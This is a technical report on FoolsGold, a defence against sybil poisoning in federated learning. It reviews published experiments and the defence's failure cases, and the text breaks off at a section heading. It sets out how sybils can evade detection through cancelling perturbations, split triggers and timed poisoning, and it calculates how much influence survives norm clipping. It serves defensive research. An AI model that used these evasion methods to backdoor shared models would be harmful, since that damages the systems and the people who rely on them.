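The two face-recognition models were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. SqueezeNet1.1 has 727,000 parameters, and VGGNet11 has 128 million.

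In the baseline, each honest client held all the training data for one class, so the number of honest clients ranged from 10 to 50 depending on the dataset. Training ran for 3,000 rounds on MNIST and KDDCup99, 500 on VGGFace2 and 100 on Amazon. Each result is the mean of five runs.

### The version behind the main results

In the main runs of the 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues set κ to 1 and switched off two parts of FoolsGold, the update history and the filter for indicative features, which they tested separately. The server therefore compared only the updates from the current round.

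This was probably enough because the clients used fairly large batches. The two clones described earlier had updates with a shared part of length 1 and noise of length 3, which gave a similarity of 0.10 in a single round. If those updates came from one image each, averaging over a batch of 50 images would divide the noise by √50, reducing it to 0.42. The similarity would then rise to 1 / (1 + 0.42²), or about 0.85, well above the 0.62 at which a client normally loses all its weight.

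The main FoolsGold results show that similarity between client updates within a round can expose sybils that train on the same data in large batches. They don't show whether comparing a long history of updates would also make honest clients with similar data look suspicious.

### One, five and 990 sybils

The sybils in the main tests used label flipping. Fung and colleagues gave the following figures in their conference slides.

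| | MNIST accuracy | MNIST attack success | VGGFace2 accuracy | VGGFace2 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no attack | 91% | – | 75% | – |
| FoolsGold, no attack | 92% | – | 78% | – |
| FoolsGold, 1 sybil | 74% | 23% | 62% | 44% |
| FoolsGold, 5 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | 78% | 0.1% |
| FoolsGold, 990 sybils | 91% | 0.1% | not given | not given |

FoolsGold stopped 990 sybils as well as it stopped five, although there were only ten honest clients. No rule that depends on an honest majority could do this. FoolsGold also did not reduce accuracy when there was no attack.

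Fung and colleagues also ran several attacks at once. On MNIST, VGGFace2 and Amazon, five groups of five sybils each flipped a different label. On KDDCup99, sybils labelled five kinds of malicious traffic as normal. FoolsGold prevented most of these attacks and kept accuracy high.

FoolsGold did much worse against a single attacker, as expected, since there were no other attackers' updates for that client's to resemble. Accuracy also fell by 18 percentage points. Misreading 23% of one digit accounts for only 2 or 3 of those points, because each digit makes up about a tenth of the MNIST test images, so the rest of the loss needs a separate explanation.

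FoolsGold may even have lowered accuracy. In the preprint's opening experiment, the figures for one sybil and no defence work out at about 86% overall accuracy. With FoolsGold, accuracy was 74%. The comparison is rough because these are separate sets of runs, but the gap is large.

### Honest clients that lose their weight

The most likely cause is that FoolsGold penalised an honest client along with the attacker. A lone sybil and the honest client with genuine 7s may be each other's closest match, in which case pardoning helps neither and both lose weight. With five sybils, each sybil's closest match is another sybil, so pardoning can restore the honest client's weight.

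The backdoor test fits this explanation. When one client trained on images marked with a white pixel and labelled as 7, Fung and colleagues found an attack success rate of 0, but accuracy fell below 80% because the model rarely recognised 7s. FoolsGold had stopped the attacker and, in effect, the client that held the 7s. A server operator who looked only at the attack success rate would miss this loss of accuracy.

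The same thing happened on KDDCup99, where Fung and colleagues report that FoolsGold treated an honest client as colluding with the lone attacker, and the model predicted that client's class less accurately. In a baseline where each class belongs to one client, a single false positive can remove a whole class from the model. If many clients held each class, the same mistake would do less damage, but more pairs of honest clients could send similar updates.

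### The comparison with robust rules

The comparison of FoolsGold with Multi-Krum, the median and the trimmed mean covered label-flipping and backdoor attacks. It used up to nine sybils against ten clients that each held data for a single digit. FoolsGold withstood both attacks and was weakest when there was only one sybil.

Multi-Krum failed even though the server was given the true number of sybils. For the trimmed mean, Fung and colleagues instead fixed β, the fraction of values removed from each end, at 10% or 20%. Even in the largest test, with nine sybils among 19 clients, these settings remove only one or three values from each end. The trimmed mean's failure against larger groups is therefore weak evidence of how a higher β would have performed. The median doesn't require choosing β, but it is poorly suited to clients that each hold data from only one class, even without an attack.

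The comparison also reports only attack success, not each rule's effect on accuracy. It does show that a server can't rely on these three rules to stop sybils when its clients hold very different data. It is much weaker evidence about clients with similar data, the setting the rules were designed for.

The preprint includes one more baseline, Reject on Negative Influence (RONI), which tests each update on validation data and rejects those that reduce accuracy. Fung and colleagues gave the server 10,000 validation images covering all ten digits, which their threat model doesn't normally allow. With ten honest clients and five sybils, RONI gave every client a negative score in every round, except the honest client with the 1s. An update from a client that has only 4s makes the model worse at other digits, so RONI rejects it even if the client is honest.

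Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold with FedAvg clients in this group of experiments. The results were almost the same as with FedSGD, so they used FedSGD for all the later experiments.

### Other targets, mixed data and small batches

Fung and colleagues ran the five-sybil attack on MNIST for all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false label, because an attack that makes the model classify 1s as 7s might be unusually easy to detect. The highest attack success rate was 2%.

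Fung and colleagues also let sybils mix their poisoned data with correctly labelled data, or with data for a second attack that turned 4s into 9s. The poisoned share ranged from 20% to 80%. The highest average attack success rate was 0.3% on MNIST, and the attack never succeeded on KDDCup99 or Amazon. They credit the update history for these low rates.

Small batches had more effect. With batches of 1 to 100 examples, attack success stayed at or near zero on MNIST and KDDCup99. On Amazon, it reached 4.76% when each client trained on one review at a time. Amazon has the most features of the three datasets, and Fung and colleagues attribute the result to updates varying more in such a large feature space.

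The Amazon figures are imprecise because the test set, 30% of the reviews, has about nine reviews per class. In a single run, one misclassified review changes the attack success rate by around 11 percentage points.

### When clients share classes

Real clients seldom hold only one class each, so the tests with overlapping data matter more in practice than the baseline. In the 2020 paper, Fung and colleagues gave each client a mixture of data from one class and data drawn evenly from all classes. They varied the evenly drawn share from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points, separately for honest clients and sybils, which gave 25 combinations. Five sybils attacked by labelling all their 0s as 1s.

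According to the FoolsGold paper, the attack success rate stayed below 1% in every combination on both MNIST and VGGFace2, although one entry in its VGGFace2 figure is 1.2%. Mixing in ordinary data did not let the sybils evade FoolsGold.

Five of the 25 combinations are weak tests of FoolsGold, though. However the data is divided, the ten honest clients together hold about one client's worth of correctly labelled 0s. Five sybils with only poisoned data hold five clients' worth, so they would overpower the honest clients if there were no defence. But when the sybils' data is evenly drawn, only a tenth of it is poisoned, so together they hold just half a client's worth of poisoned data. By Fung and colleagues' own condition, that attack should fail even under plain FedAvg. In the other 20 combinations the sybils have the advantage, so those results are evidence for FoolsGold.

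The grid's second limitation is that it gives attack success but not accuracy. Overlap should cause trouble mainly by making honest clients resemble one another, which would lower accuracy.

In an early version of the preprint, Fung and colleagues did measure accuracy. They gave each client its own class plus a growing number of others, and accuracy fell on all three datasets as the overlap increased. When every client held every class, FoolsGold worked well again on MNIST and Amazon but very poorly on KDDCup99. The attack also succeeded on KDDCup99 when clients shared 60% or 80% of the classes.

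The FoolsGold paper attributes the false positives on KDDCup99 to the dataset's small number of features. With only 41 features, two honest clients with data from the same class have little room to differ. More features leave more room for variation, which should reduce false positives. The later grid of experiments leaves out KDDCup99, where overlap between clients' data had caused the most trouble. The low attack rates in that grid therefore don't show whether FoolsGold is safe for small models whose clients have similar data.

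### Removing one component at a time

Fung and colleagues tested three parts of FoolsGold (the update history, pardoning and the logit step) by switching each one off in a case where they expected it to matter. In the history test, five sybils attacked MNIST with 80% poisoned data and batches of one image. In the pardoning test, sybils labelled five kinds of malicious traffic in KDDCup99 as normal. In the logit test, 990 sybils attacked MNIST.

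| Component | Version | Attack success | Overall test error | Error on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | with | 0.26% | 13.6% | 13.2% |
| History | without | 35.3% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Pardoning | with | 0.57% | 4.1% | 19.7% |
| Pardoning | without | 0% | 19.8% | 99.9% |
| Logit step | with | 0.18% | 15.6% | 17.1% |
| Logit step | without | 92.9% | 47.3% | 19.1% |

The history result supports the earlier calculation about batches. With one image per batch, a single round is too noisy to identify the sybils reliably, and the model misclassified more than a third of the targeted images. An attacker chooses its own batch size, so a server that copied the simplified version from the main runs would be vulnerable to this attack.

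The attack failed with or without pardoning, but pardoning protected an honest client. Without it, the model misclassified almost all normal traffic. Normal traffic makes up about 20% of the data, so these errors account for nearly all of the 19.8% test error. FoolsGold had evidently removed the weight of the client that held the normal traffic because the sybils' updates resembled that client's.

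Even with pardoning, the model misclassified about a fifth of normal traffic, which would cause frequent false alarms in an intrusion detector. There is no error figure for normal traffic without an attack, so it is unclear how much of this error FoolsGold caused.

The logit step made the largest difference. Without it, the error was 47.3%, and most of that must have been on digits other than the targeted one, so the attack was no longer discreet.

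The 15.6% test error with the logit step corresponds to 84.4% accuracy, but the slides give 91% for 990 sybils on the same dataset. Fung and colleagues don't explain the difference. The complete algorithm may be less accurate than the simplified version used in the main runs, or the two experiments may have differed in some other way.

### Few honest clients, always present

The experiments test large numbers of sybils much more thoroughly than large numbers of honest clients. No experiment had more than 50 honest clients, and the run with 990 sybils had ten. Ten honest clients form 45 pairs, and in the baseline no two honest clients share a class. Because FoolsGold penalises a client for a close match with just one other client, this setup creates very few opportunities to penalise an honest client by mistake. A service with thousands of users, many of whom have similar habits, would create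 far more.

All clients also took part in every round, so sybils always sent their updates together. If a server instead chooses a few clients at random, a round may include only one sybil. Unless the server stores a history of client updates, that sybil would then resemble a lone attacker, the case FoolsGold handled worst.

The sybils were easy to recognise. In the label-flipping tests, they trained on the same poisoned data or on samples of it. The backdoor sybils held different images, but all of them had the same white pixel and the same label. The mixed-data tests added some variety, but every sybil still ran the ordinary training code towards the same goal.

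The face-recognition results partly extend the evidence beyond single-layer models. They come from two pretrained networks that had to tell ten people apart, and FoolsGold compared client updates only in the output layers. This is closer to fine-tuning an existing model for a small task than to training a deep network from scratch.

### Running cost

In Fung and colleagues' experiments, the FoolsGold algorithm ran in less than 1.5 seconds with 50 clients. On an ordinary processor, most of the time went into comparing pairs of clients. When they trained a face-recognition model on a graphics processor, training took so long that the extra time was negligible. Their prototype was 600 lines of unoptimised Python, 150 of them for FoolsGold. Faster methods for finding similar vectors exist.

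The run with 990 sybils had 1,000 clients in total and required 499,500 pairwise comparisons per round, which is manageable for a single-layer model. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse (2023), in *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning*, measured this growth with LeNet-5, a small convolutional network. They first reproduced the basic result on CIFAR-10, where FoolsGold resisted sybils much better than FedAvg. They then timed the similarity computation for increasing numbers of clients and confirmed that the time grew quadratically. These runs also used all the memory allocated to them.

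Memory can become a problem even when FoolsGold compares only output layers, because the server has to keep every complete update until it has computed the weights. With FedAvg, the server can add each update to a running total and delete it. A VGGNet11 update takes up about 0.5 gigabytes at four bytes per parameter, so a server running FoolsGold needs about 26 gigabytes for 50 clients and about 512 gigabytes for 1,000.

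Spreading the work over many machines reduces the load on each one but gives it fewer clients to compare. Werthenbach and Pouwelse studied decentralised learning, which has no central server and in which each participant merges its model with those of its neighbours. FoolsGold's protection there depended heavily on who was connected to whom, because a participant with only one sybil among its neighbours has no second sybil to compare it with. In their method, SybilWall, participants pass on the model histories of others, so each can compare its neighbours with clients it isn't directly connected to.

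## Where similarity weighting fails

FoolsGold assumes that an attacker uses at least two clients, that those clients send similar updates, and that honest clients send less similar ones. An attacker can get around this by using only one client or by making its sybils send dissimilar updates. The last assumption depends on the honest clients' data. If their updates are at least as similar as the sybils', FoolsGold can give the attacker more influence than plain averaging would.

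### One client per goal

A lone attacker succeeded on 23% of the targeted digits in the MNIST label-flipping test, but it can do more if it crafts its update directly. Fung and colleagues ran a test on MNIST in which five sybils flipped labels while another client used model replacement. FoolsGold stopped the sybils but not the single client.

An attacker with many identities can also evade similarity weighting by giving each identity a separate goal. Suppose one sybil labels 1s as 7s and another labels 4s as 9s. In a single-layer classifier, each digit has its own parameters, so the first sybil mainly changes those for 1 and 7, and the second those for 4 and 9. Their updates therefore have low similarity, and the server treats them as coming from unrelated clients. Fung and colleagues did not test this case when they ran several attacks at once on MNIST. They gave each goal to five sybils,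 so every sybil had four close matches.

Published attacks already divide goals in this way. *SoK*, which reviewed 19 studies of multi-client backdoors, describes two attacks, DMBA and MT-FBA, in which different malicious clients have different triggers and target labels. The three defences it lists that DMBA was tested against do not include FoolsGold. Dividing the goals leaves only one client working on each. One client may be enough for a rare input, but if ten honest clients hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted images, one poisoned update of ordinary length will probably achieve little.

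### Perturbations that cancel

To evade similarity weighting, sybils that share a goal must send updates that differ from each other without weakening the attack. Fung and colleagues devised a way to do this and tested it against their own defence, FoolsGold. The attacker takes a poisoned update a and a second vector ζ unrelated to the attack. One sybil sends a + ζ and the other sends a − ζ. When the server adds the two updates, ζ cancels and 2a remains.

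For example, let a = (1, 0) and ζ = (0, 1). The sybils send a + ζ = (1, 1) and a − ζ = (1, −1), which are perpendicular, so their similarity is 0. Their sum is (2, 0), the same as if both had sent a.

More generally, suppose a has length 1, and ζ has length r and is perpendicular to a. Both updates then have length √(1 + r²), and their cosine similarity is

(1 − r²) / (1 + r²).

Once r exceeds about 0.67, the similarity falls below 0.38, the level below which FoolsGold normally gives full weight. At that point, each update is only about 20% longer than a. At r = 1, the similarity is 0 and each update is 41% longer than a.

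The trick works only if both sybils take part in the same round and get the same weight, because otherwise part of ζ stays in the model. They must also use the same ζ in every round. If they drew a new one each time, the perturbations would largely average out of their update histories, as batch noise does. After T rounds, the similarity between the histories would be about (T − r²) / (T + r²). For r = 0.67, that is 0.91 after ten rounds.

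Larger groups of sybils need larger perturbations. Fung and colleagues suggest adding more pairs, each with a ζ perpendicular to the others. Two sybils from different pairs have a similarity of 1 / (1 + r²), because their perturbations don't oppose each other. Reducing this below 0.38 requires an r of about 1.28, which makes each update 63% longer than a. There are plenty of perpendicular directions, since even the single-layer MNIST model has 7,840 parameters.

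### How far the feature filter helps

Fung and colleagues counter this attack with the indicative-feature filter. If the attacker has put ζ in parameters that the model doesn't need, the filter removes ζ from the comparison and leaves the shared part a.

They tested this on MNIST by varying the share of parameters that the server compared from 0.1% to 100%. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters, but its success rate fell to nearly zero when the server kept fewer than 10% (784). At 1%, or about 78 parameters, main-task accuracy began to fall because honest clients also looked alike. The safe range on this dataset was therefore between 1% and 10%, and an operator with no test data and no known attack would have trouble finding it. Soft weighting did about as well as the best threshold without requiring the operator to choose one.

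MNIST suits the filter because many of its pixels are almost always black. An attacker also doesn't have to hide ζ in useless parameters, because ζ cancels in the sum and leaves the model unchanged wherever it lies. In the example with (1, 1) and (1, −1), suppose the second parameter helps the model recognise some other digit. The server then has good reason to include it, and the sybils' similarity stays at 0. The attacker can easily find such parameters by ranking the shared model's output parameters by size, just as the server does. Fung and colleagues probably did not test this version, because their filter removed the perturbation, which it would not have done if the perturbation had lain mainly in the largest 10% of parameters.

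In a deep network, sybils can also send identical poisoned changes to the inner layers, because FoolsGold compares only the output layer. If they added perturbations to the output layer that cancelled each other out, the server would compare only the part of their updates that differs.

### Poisoning only while similarity is low

In their second test, Fung and colleagues assumed an attacker that computes FoolsGold's similarity score in advance. The attacker can do this because it has its own sybils' update histories and can compare them as the server would. Before each round, every sybil checks its highest similarity to another sybil. If that similarity is above a threshold τ, the sybil sends only a harmless perturbation. Otherwise it sends a poisoned update.

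A low τ makes the sybils harder to detect but leaves them fewer rounds in which to poison the model. If each sybil sends poisoned updates in a quarter of rounds, the attacker needs four sybils to match one honest client whose data opposes the attack.

Fung and colleagues ran this attack on MNIST with two sybils that also used cancelling perturbations, while the server used soft weighting. FoolsGold detected the attack whenever τ was above 0.27. The usual cut-off is higher, at 0.38, perhaps because one poisoned update can raise the sybils' similarity well above the threshold before they next check it. In their 2018 preprint, they also report that at τ = 0.01 the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each opposing honest client. Without FoolsGold, the attacker would only have needed to outnumber those clients.

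FoolsGold therefore increased the number of sybils this attack needs about tenfold. In the MNIST setup, each digit had one honest client, so ten sybils would be enough. If 1,000 honest clients held the targeted class, the attacker would need about 10,000 sybils. That is a serious obstacle if each sybil needs its own phone, but a minor one if a script can register them.

The best threshold also depends on the number of honest clients, their data and the server's feature filter, none of which the attacker knows. Fung and colleagues consider this a real difficulty. But the attacker sees the shared model every round, so it can start with a low τ and adjust it after checking whether the attack is working, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggested for boost factors.

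Fung and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough sybils and a low enough threshold can defeat FoolsGold. In their preprint, they propose adding randomness, for example by building the history from a random subset of a client's updates or by comparing random subsets of the updates. They did not test either idea. Randomness would make it harder for sybils to predict their score, and so to time their poisoning. It would help less against perturbations spread evenly over all parameters, because two updates have about the same similarity on a random subset of parameters as on all of them.

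### Splitting a trigger between clients

Sybils can also differ because they train on different poisoned data. In the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) that Xie and colleagues introduced in 2020, each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger. For example, four clients might each add a different short bar to the corner of an image and all use the same target label. The shared model then responds to the complete four-bar pattern. The clients' updates should be less alike than those of clones, although all of them push the model towards the same label. Fung and colleagues name distributed backdoors among the attacks that FoolsGold doesn't defend against well.

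The evidence that distributed backdoor attacks (DBA) outperform centralized ones is weaker than it looks. According to *SoK*, the original tests, including those against FoolsGold, compared four clients who each held one piece of the trigger with a single client who held all of it. Four clients also send more poisoned updates than one, so the comparison can't show whether splitting the trigger made the attack stronger.

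*SoK* separated the effect of adding attackers from the effect of splitting the trigger by testing a third case, in which four clients all use the complete trigger. Its main experiments used MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with non-IID data spread across 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. Adding attackers raised the attack success rate in every run, with average increases of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the setting. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions had the same tuning.

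*SoK* also recreated one of DBA's own settings, in which four clients each send one boosted update. A hundred rounds after the attack ended, the split trigger's success rate was still 8.5 points higher than that of a single attacker who had sent one update. Four clients with the complete trigger were 22.8 points ahead of that attacker, and one attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four clients. Most of DBA's advantage in this setting therefore comes from the number of poisoned updates.

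Splitting the trigger helped when the pieces were far apart. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier, the split trigger was 9.6 points behind the complete trigger after 100 clean rounds when its bars were close together, but 16.6 points ahead when they were in the four corners of the image. Models trained on separate pieces also responded to each piece on its own. The best single piece typically achieved 86% of the complete trigger's success rate, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger.

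The important comparison for FoolsGold is between four clients that use the same complete trigger and four that each use a different piece of it, because only the first group sends near-identical updates. *SoK* made this comparison with other defences but not with FoolsGold. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust (which scores updates against a trusted reference) accepted poisoned updates somewhat less often from the split attack than from the complete one. This result doesn't carry over to FoolsGold, because those filters reject updates that stand out, while FoolsGold down-weights updates that resemble each other. Splitting the trigger could make no difference to Multi-Krum and still hide sybils from FoolsGold. None of the 19 studies that *SoK* reviewed had compared split and complete triggers used by the same attackers, so whether splitting defeats FoolsGold remains an open question.

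Other attacks keep the trigger whole and coordinate the updates. *SoK* describes CerP (Lyu et al., 2023) as an attack that optimises the trigger and constrains the malicious models at the same time. An extended version, CoBA, controlled 20% of the clients and reportedly had a success rate above 60% after 100 rounds of normal training. An attacker who knows about FoolsGold can add low similarity between its own updates to the goals of this joint optimisation. The sybils would then become dissimilar while learning the backdoor, without needing a separate perturbation.

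To coordinate their updates in every round, malicious clients must communicate and take part at the same time. *SoK* treats this as a burden on the attacker. The burden is real for an attacker who has compromised phones in different places, but small for one who runs all the sybils on one computer.

### When honest clients are the ones that look alike

All these attacks try to make sybils differ from one another as much as honest clients do. If the honest clients are very similar, the attacker can make the sybils differ even more, so that they look more honest than the honest clients. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* shows this in an experiment with ten simulated hospitals.

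The hospitals trained a model to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, using 546,028 admissions from one medical database. The hospitals differed widely in size, and their death rates ranged from 0.11% to 10.5%. The model was a small neural network with 32 inputs and 4,225 parameters. Training lasted 50 rounds, and between two and 15 sybils joined in round 10. The FoolsGold version included update histories, pardoning and the logit step, but not the feature filter.

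FoolsGold did very well at first, when all the sybils sent the same random vector. Their similarity was 1, so FoolsGold gave them no weight from the first round of the attack onward. The model's AUC (0.5 is guessing) was 0.888 for every number of sybils, even when 15 of the 25 clients were sybils, compared with 0.889 without an attack.

In the adaptive version, each sybil added its own noise to the common vector:

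v + σεₛ

Here v is the random vector that all sybils share, εₛ is the noise of sybil s, and σ sets its strength. The expected similarity between two sybils is 1 / (1 + σ²), which is 0.99 for σ = 0.1, 0.92 for σ = 0.3 and 0.5 for σ = 1. With ten sybils, FoolsGold still reached an AUC of 0.893 at both lower noise levels. At σ = 1, five sybils were enough to lower the AUC to 0.464, which is worse than guessing. The sybils' share of the total weight rose from about a third in round 10 to 100% by round 26, so all ten hospitals ended up with no weight.

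The hospitals lost their weight because their updates were more similar to one another than the sybils' were. The hospitals differed in size and death rate, but they all trained models to predict the risk of death from the same 32 inputs. Each hospital also rebalanced its training data between deaths and survivors, which may have removed some of their differences. This fits Fung and colleagues' explanation for the false positives on KDDCup99, which also had few features.

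#### How rescaling turns against the hospitals

Rescaling had protected the similar hospitals before the attack, but it does so only if no client is clearly less similar than the rest. Sybils with a similarity of 0.5 have a raw weight of 0.5. If this is the largest raw weight, rescaling doubles every weight. A hospital whose closest match has a similarity of 0.85 then goes from 0.15 to 0.30, which the logit step reduces to 0. The sybils go from 0.5 to 1 and keep full weight.

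When the sybils' similarity is 0.5, a hospital starts to lose weight at a similarity of about 0.69 and has none left at 0.81. Since the sybils held all the weight by round 26, every hospital's similarity after pardoning must have been above roughly 0.81 by then. The attack may have raised the hospitals' similarity. As the sybils damage the shared model, the hospitals all send updates that would repair it, so their updates become more similar and FoolsGold penalises them more.

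FoolsGold's pardoning can't help hospitals that are each other's closest match. The missing feature filter probably wouldn't have helped either. The sybils' noise covered every parameter, so any selection would have shown a similarity of about 0.5.

Comparing update histories can expose sybils that draw new noise each round. If the sybils had done this while keeping the same v, the similarity between their histories at σ = 1 would have been about T / (T + 1) after T rounds, or 0.91 after ten. But the noise in the study's formula depends on the sybil and not on the round, which suggests that each sybil kept the same noise vector throughout.

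Even a single attacker might be enough. In the earlier example, nine similar clients lost all their weight to a tenth with unusual data. If the tenth were an attacker, it would control the model completely, whereas FedAvg with equal weights would give it a tenth of the total. The hospital experiment did not test this case because it always used at least two sybils.

#### How far the result carries

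This experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would get through in the same way, because the sybils were trying to ruin the model and sent very large updates. Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold against targeted poisoning and left oversized updates to another defence. A random vector of 4,225 entries with variance 1 has a length of about 65, or about 92 with the noise at σ = 1, and the study describes the vectors as far larger than honest updates.

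A targeted attacker could still aim for the same reversal with cancelling perturbations. Two sybils with r = 1 have a similarity of 0 and a raw weight of about 1. Any honest client with a similarity above 0.62 would then lose all its weight. The sybils' updates would need to be only 41% longer than the poisoned part. Fung and colleagues' tests with overlapping data could not reveal this problem because their sybils ran ordinary training code towards a single goal, so their updates stayed more alike than those of the honest clients.

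On non-IID data, the older robust rules Krum and the median tend to discount honest clients with unusual data, whereas FoolsGold is more likely to discount those with common data. If eight hospitals had very different data and two had similar data, FoolsGold would remove the similar pair's weight even without an attack, and the model would learn little about their patients.

As one remedy, Fung and colleagues suggested in 2018 that the server also require a minimum similarity and reject updates that resemble no other client's. This would probably have excluded the random vectors in the hospital experiment, but it would also exclude honest clients with unusual data. An attacker could easily meet the requirement. If its poisoned update has length 1 and is perpendicular to the direction in which honest clients are moving the model, adding a vector of length 0.31 in that direction gives it a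 similarity of 0.3 to their movement. Cosine similarity reduces thousands of parameters to one number, so updates with very different effects can have the same score.

### Choosing an attack to suit the rule

The hospital experiment included several other defences. The table shows the AUC with ten sybils, half of all clients. In the last column, the sybils trained on real records with inverted labels instead of sending random vectors. Patients who had died counted as survivors and vice versa.

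| Defence | Identical (σ = 0) | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 1 | Inverted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | 0.888 | 0.893 | 0.893 | failed | 0.892 |
| Krum | below 0.5 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.897 | 0.113 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.792 | 0.186 |
| Norm clipping | 0.880 | not given | not given | not given | 0.202 |

When the sybils were identical, Krum chose one of them and FoolsGold rejected them. Once noise had moved the sybils apart, Krum chose an honest hospital and FoolsGold accepted the sybils. No single noise level defeated every rule, but an attacker who knows which rule the server uses can choose the level that defeats it.

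The results with inverted labels support Fung and colleagues' original claim about FoolsGold for sybils that run normal training code, even when the honest clients have similar data. These sybils trained towards one goal, so their updates were similar, and FoolsGold kept their combined weight below 4% in every round. With ten sybils, it was the only tested aggregation rule that still produced a useful model.

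Norm clipping shortened any update longer than the round's median to the median length. It held against ten identical sybils because of how the software picks the median. With ten long sybil updates and ten short honest ones, there are two middle lengths, and the software uses the lower one, which came from an honest hospital. With 15 sybils, the median was a sybil's length, and the AUC fell to 0.435. Clipping did not stop clients that inverted their labels, because their updates were of ordinary length.

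### Checking identity instead

The same study proposes that the server check an update's sender before its contents. A trusted authority, such as a licensing board, gives each real hospital a digital credential. Before sending an update, the hospital uses this credential to record a fingerprint of the update in a shared ledger. The server uses only updates that match a recorded fingerprint. A sybil without a credential can't record a fingerprint, so the server never aggregates its updates.

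This identity gate rejected all 15,785 sybil submissions during training. With the gate and plain FedAvg, the AUC was 0.873 at every share of identical sybils, compared with 0.874 without an attack. When the server also used the coordinate-wise median on the admitted updates, the AUC was 0.893 with 5, 10 or 15 sybils. Recording the fingerprints added about 1% to training time on a local test network. The noise level made no difference because the gate doesn't use the contents of an update.

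The gate can't stop a real hospital that poisons its own updates. When the largest hospital inverted its labels, the average AUC with the gate and FedAvg fell to 0.746, mainly because one of the three runs ended at 0.480. When the two largest hospitals did so, the average fell to 0.411. With the median instead of FedAvg, it stayed at 0.894 with one attacker and 0.893 with two, because the attackers were a clear minority of the ten hospitals. The study did not test FoolsGold behind the gate, where a single dishonest hospital would again be a lone attacker, with no other attacker's updates resembling its own.

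The gate's protection also depends on the authority that issues the credentials. If the authority approves a hospital that doesn't exist, the attacker has a sybil again. Licensed hospitals are a favourable case because someone already keeps a list of them, whereas no such list exists for a phone app with millions of anonymous users.

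## Combining size and direction checks

Norm clipping and FoolsGold have nearly opposite weaknesses, since clipping doesn't limit how many clients can push the model in the same direction and FoolsGold doesn't account for the length of each update.

Suppose a round has 30 clients, the norm bound M is 3, and the server divides the sum of the updates by 30. A lone attacker that boosts its update to length 60 moves the model by 2 under FoolsGold but by 0.1 under clipping. Ten clones that each send an update of length 3 together move the model by 1.0 under clipping, but not at all under FoolsGold once their weights have fallen to 0. Using both checks limits the lone attacker to 0.1 and the clones to 0. The ABBR experiment on CIFAR-10 supports the lone-attacker case, since clipping stopped boosted updates that FoolsGold had accepted.

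### Clipping before comparing

Clipping an update doesn't change its direction, so its cosine similarity to the other updates in that round stays the same. If FoolsGold compares only current updates, as in most of Fung and colleagues' experiments, the server computes the same FoolsGold weights whether it clips before or after the comparison.

When FoolsGold compares update histories, clipping updates before adding them to the history makes it harder for sybils to hide their earlier similarity, because long updates then change the sum less. In an earlier example, two sybils with identical histories of length 10 reduced their similarity to about 0.01 by each adding one random update of length 100. If the server first clips each update to length 3, the similarity stays at 100 / (100 + 9), or about 0.92, and both sybils still get zero weight. They would need 19 rounds of random vectors to bring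 it below 0.38, but only three if one sends ζ and the other −ζ, with ζ perpendicular to their histories.

Clipping can also make honest clients' histories more or less similar. Suppose two clients each send a first update of length 10 in the same direction, and then each sends five updates of length 1 in a direction of its own. Their histories have a similarity of 0.80, and FoolsGold would normally reduce both clients' weights to zero. Clipping updates to a maximum length of 3 lowers the similarity to 0.26, and both clients keep full weight. If the first updates point in separate directions and the later ones in a shared direction, clipping raises the similarity from 0.20 to 0.74. An operator who adds clipping to a working FoolsGold server therefore has to check again which honest clients lose weight.

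### What the pair still allows

An attacker who knows about both checks can add perturbations that cancel, with one sybil sending a + ζ and another sending a − ζ. FoolsGold alone does not limit the size of ζ, since an update can be as long as the attacker likes. Under a norm bound, ζ uses up part of the allowed length. The calculation below of how much influence remains is original to this report.

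Suppose two sybils send updates of length M, and let h be the share of M that lies in the harmful direction. The perturbation then has length M√(1 − h²), and the similarity between the two updates is

h² − (1 − h²) = 2h² − 1.

With κ = 1, a client normally keeps full weight if its similarity is at most 0.38. At that limit, h = √(1.38 / 2), or about 0.83, so each sybil retains 83% of M in the harmful direction.

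With n sybils, the attacker does best by spreading the perturbations evenly, so that they sum to zero and every pair of updates has the same similarity s. The sum of the updates then has length M√(n + n(n − 1)s), and each sybil's share is

h = √((1 + (n − 1)s) / n).

As n grows, this approaches √s, which is about 0.61 for s = 0.38.

| Sybils | Share of M each retains | Combined push with both checks | Combined push with clipping alone |
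|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.0M | 1M |
| 2 | 83% | 1.7M | 2M |
| 5 | 71% | 3.5M | 5M |
| 10 | 66% | 6.6M | 10M |
| 100 | 62% | 62M | 100M |

The sybils' total influence still grows with their number. In the round with 30 clients, ten sybils could move the model by 0.66, compared with 1.0 under clipping alone. An attacker would need about 162 perturbed sybils to match the influence that 100 clones have under clipping alone, which is a small obstacle where new identities are easy to create.

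Sybils don't gain by using smaller perturbations and accepting a lower weight. In a large group with a similarity of 0.40, each update would have 63% of M in the harmful direction, but its weight of 0.91 would reduce that harmful contribution to 57% of M. Two sybils that alternate between poisoned updates and pure perturbations would also do worse, because they could send poison in only about 60% of rounds.

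The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- All the sybils take part in every round and keep the same perturbations, so their histories are as dissimilar as their single updates.
- The sybils know M and can shrink the poisoned part of an update without making the attack fail.
- FoolsGold compares all parameters and gives them equal importance.
- No honest client closely resembles a sybil, and at least one client has a similarity near 0 to all others, so rescaling has no effect.

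If the honest clients resemble one another, the sybils can retain more of M. When the largest raw weight is 0.6, the cut-off for full weight rises to 0.63, so two sybils keep 90% of M each, and sybils in a large group keep 79% each. If the honest clients are so similar that they lose their weight, as in the hospital experiment, the norm bound limits only how fast the attacker can move the model.

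#### With the feature filter

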